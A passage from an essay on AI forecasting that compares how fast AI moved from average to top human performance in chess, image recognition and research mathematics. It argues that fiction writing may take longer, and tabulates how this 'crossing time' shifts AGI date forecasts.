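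Mathematics has moved even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which makes the benchmark, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Errors in the old problems may have lowered earlier scores, but they could hardly account for most of the rise.

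The average adult would probably solve none of these problems, so the whole rise from 5% to 97.6% took place within the upper part of the human range. On an easier part of FrontierMath, teams of mathematicians and strong students had together solved 35% of the problems in four and a half hours, with internet access. More time would have raised their score, but the result gives some idea of how hard the questions are for skilled people.

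Chess took 49 years, while research-level mathematics problems took very little time. Chess programmers began with very slow computers and wrote much of the strategy by hand, while recent systems learn from huge amounts of data and can apply what they know about one subject to another. This makes the older cases a poor guide to the future, and the recent ones more relevant. But another reason the recent cases were fast may be that researchers built benchmarks for skills that AI was already improving at.

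METR found that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years, but progress may look different on a wider range of tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) challenges the idea that AI's ability to do work tasks surges this suddenly. If improvement is gradual, a system will spend longer able to do some examples of a task and not others, and people will have more time to disagree about whether it has met the standard.

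### Whether creative work will take longer

Developers can quickly and reliably check whether a model has won a game or written a valid formal proof, so they can train it on its own attempts by rewarding the ones that succeed. They can't judge fiction as quickly or reliably, and Marcus suspects that Astra, like other recent models, performs best on tasks with verifiable results.

General readers chose prompted AI passages over those by trained writers in 57% of judgments. If the same share of readers preferred one of two novels, developers would need about 190 people to read both before they could distinguish that preference from chance. At almost seven hours a book, one comparison would take more than 2,500 hours of reading, and training a model might take many thousands of comparisons. A program can check a formal proof in far less time and give the same answer on every run.

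Developers have cheaper but worse substitutes. AI judges can read a novel in seconds, but they are unreliable on individual stories. Comparing short passages costs less than comparing whole books, but a model can't learn to plan a long plot from them. Even with unlimited readers, a model would mainly learn what many people like now, a limit much like the one Cowen saw in rubrics.

After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's books, experts preferred its imitations to those of trained writers, and nobody had to score its attempts during training. If good books can teach a model to write well, the lack of a clear score may be less of an obstacle than it seems. But the model learned by imitating writers who were already excellent, and the passages were short. Such training may quickly improve a model's prose from ordinary to very good without helping it write something that changes what people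 think good prose is.

AI will probably take longer to equal the best novelists than to equal the best solvers of mathematical problems. How much longer is very uncertain. Physical theories can take years to confirm, so the Nobel-calibre task may be slow too.

### How the crossing time changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will reach the typical human's level between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037, and is equally likely to do so at any time in that period. Under the typical-human standard, the median date for AGI is the start of 2032, and there is an 80% chance of AGI by the start of 2035. Under the best-human standard, the forecaster has to add the number of years AI takes to get from the typical human's level to the best human's.

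| Crossing time | Median date under the best-human standard | Chance by the start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 70% |
| 3 years, as in image recognition | 2035 | 50% |
| 5 years, as the Lab expects for technical benchmarks | 2037 | 30% |
| 33 years, as in chess from the average player | 2065 | 0% |

If AI takes one year to get from the typical-human standard to the best-human standard, the choice of standard hardly matters. It moves the median forecast by less than the difference between two groups on the same panel, and people who disagree about the definition will soon agree that AGI exists. If the crossing takes 33 years, the forecaster's view of AI progress before 2035 barely affects the forecast under the best-human standard, and people could disagree for a generation about whether AGI had arrived and all be correct under their own standards.

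AI will take different amounts of time to go from average to best human performance in different fields, so the forecast also depends on how many fields must reach the higher level. If AI matches the average person in mathematics, biology and fiction at the start of 2032, it might then take one year to match the best people in mathematics, five in biology and 33 in fiction. A forecaster who requires the higher level in most fields would then date AGI to 2037, while one who requires it in all three would date it to 2065.

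AI also reaches the average at different times for different skills. Models from 2024 seem to write short prose better than a typical adult, so the crossing from average to best has begun for this skill. AI will equal the best writers of short prose in 2027 if the crossing takes three years, and in 2057 if it takes 33. Brundage needs at least one prize-calibre achievement by the end of 2027. If he is relying on a book or a screenplay, AI must make the crossing about as fast as it did in image recognition, and in works hundreds of times longer than the passages on which it has done well.
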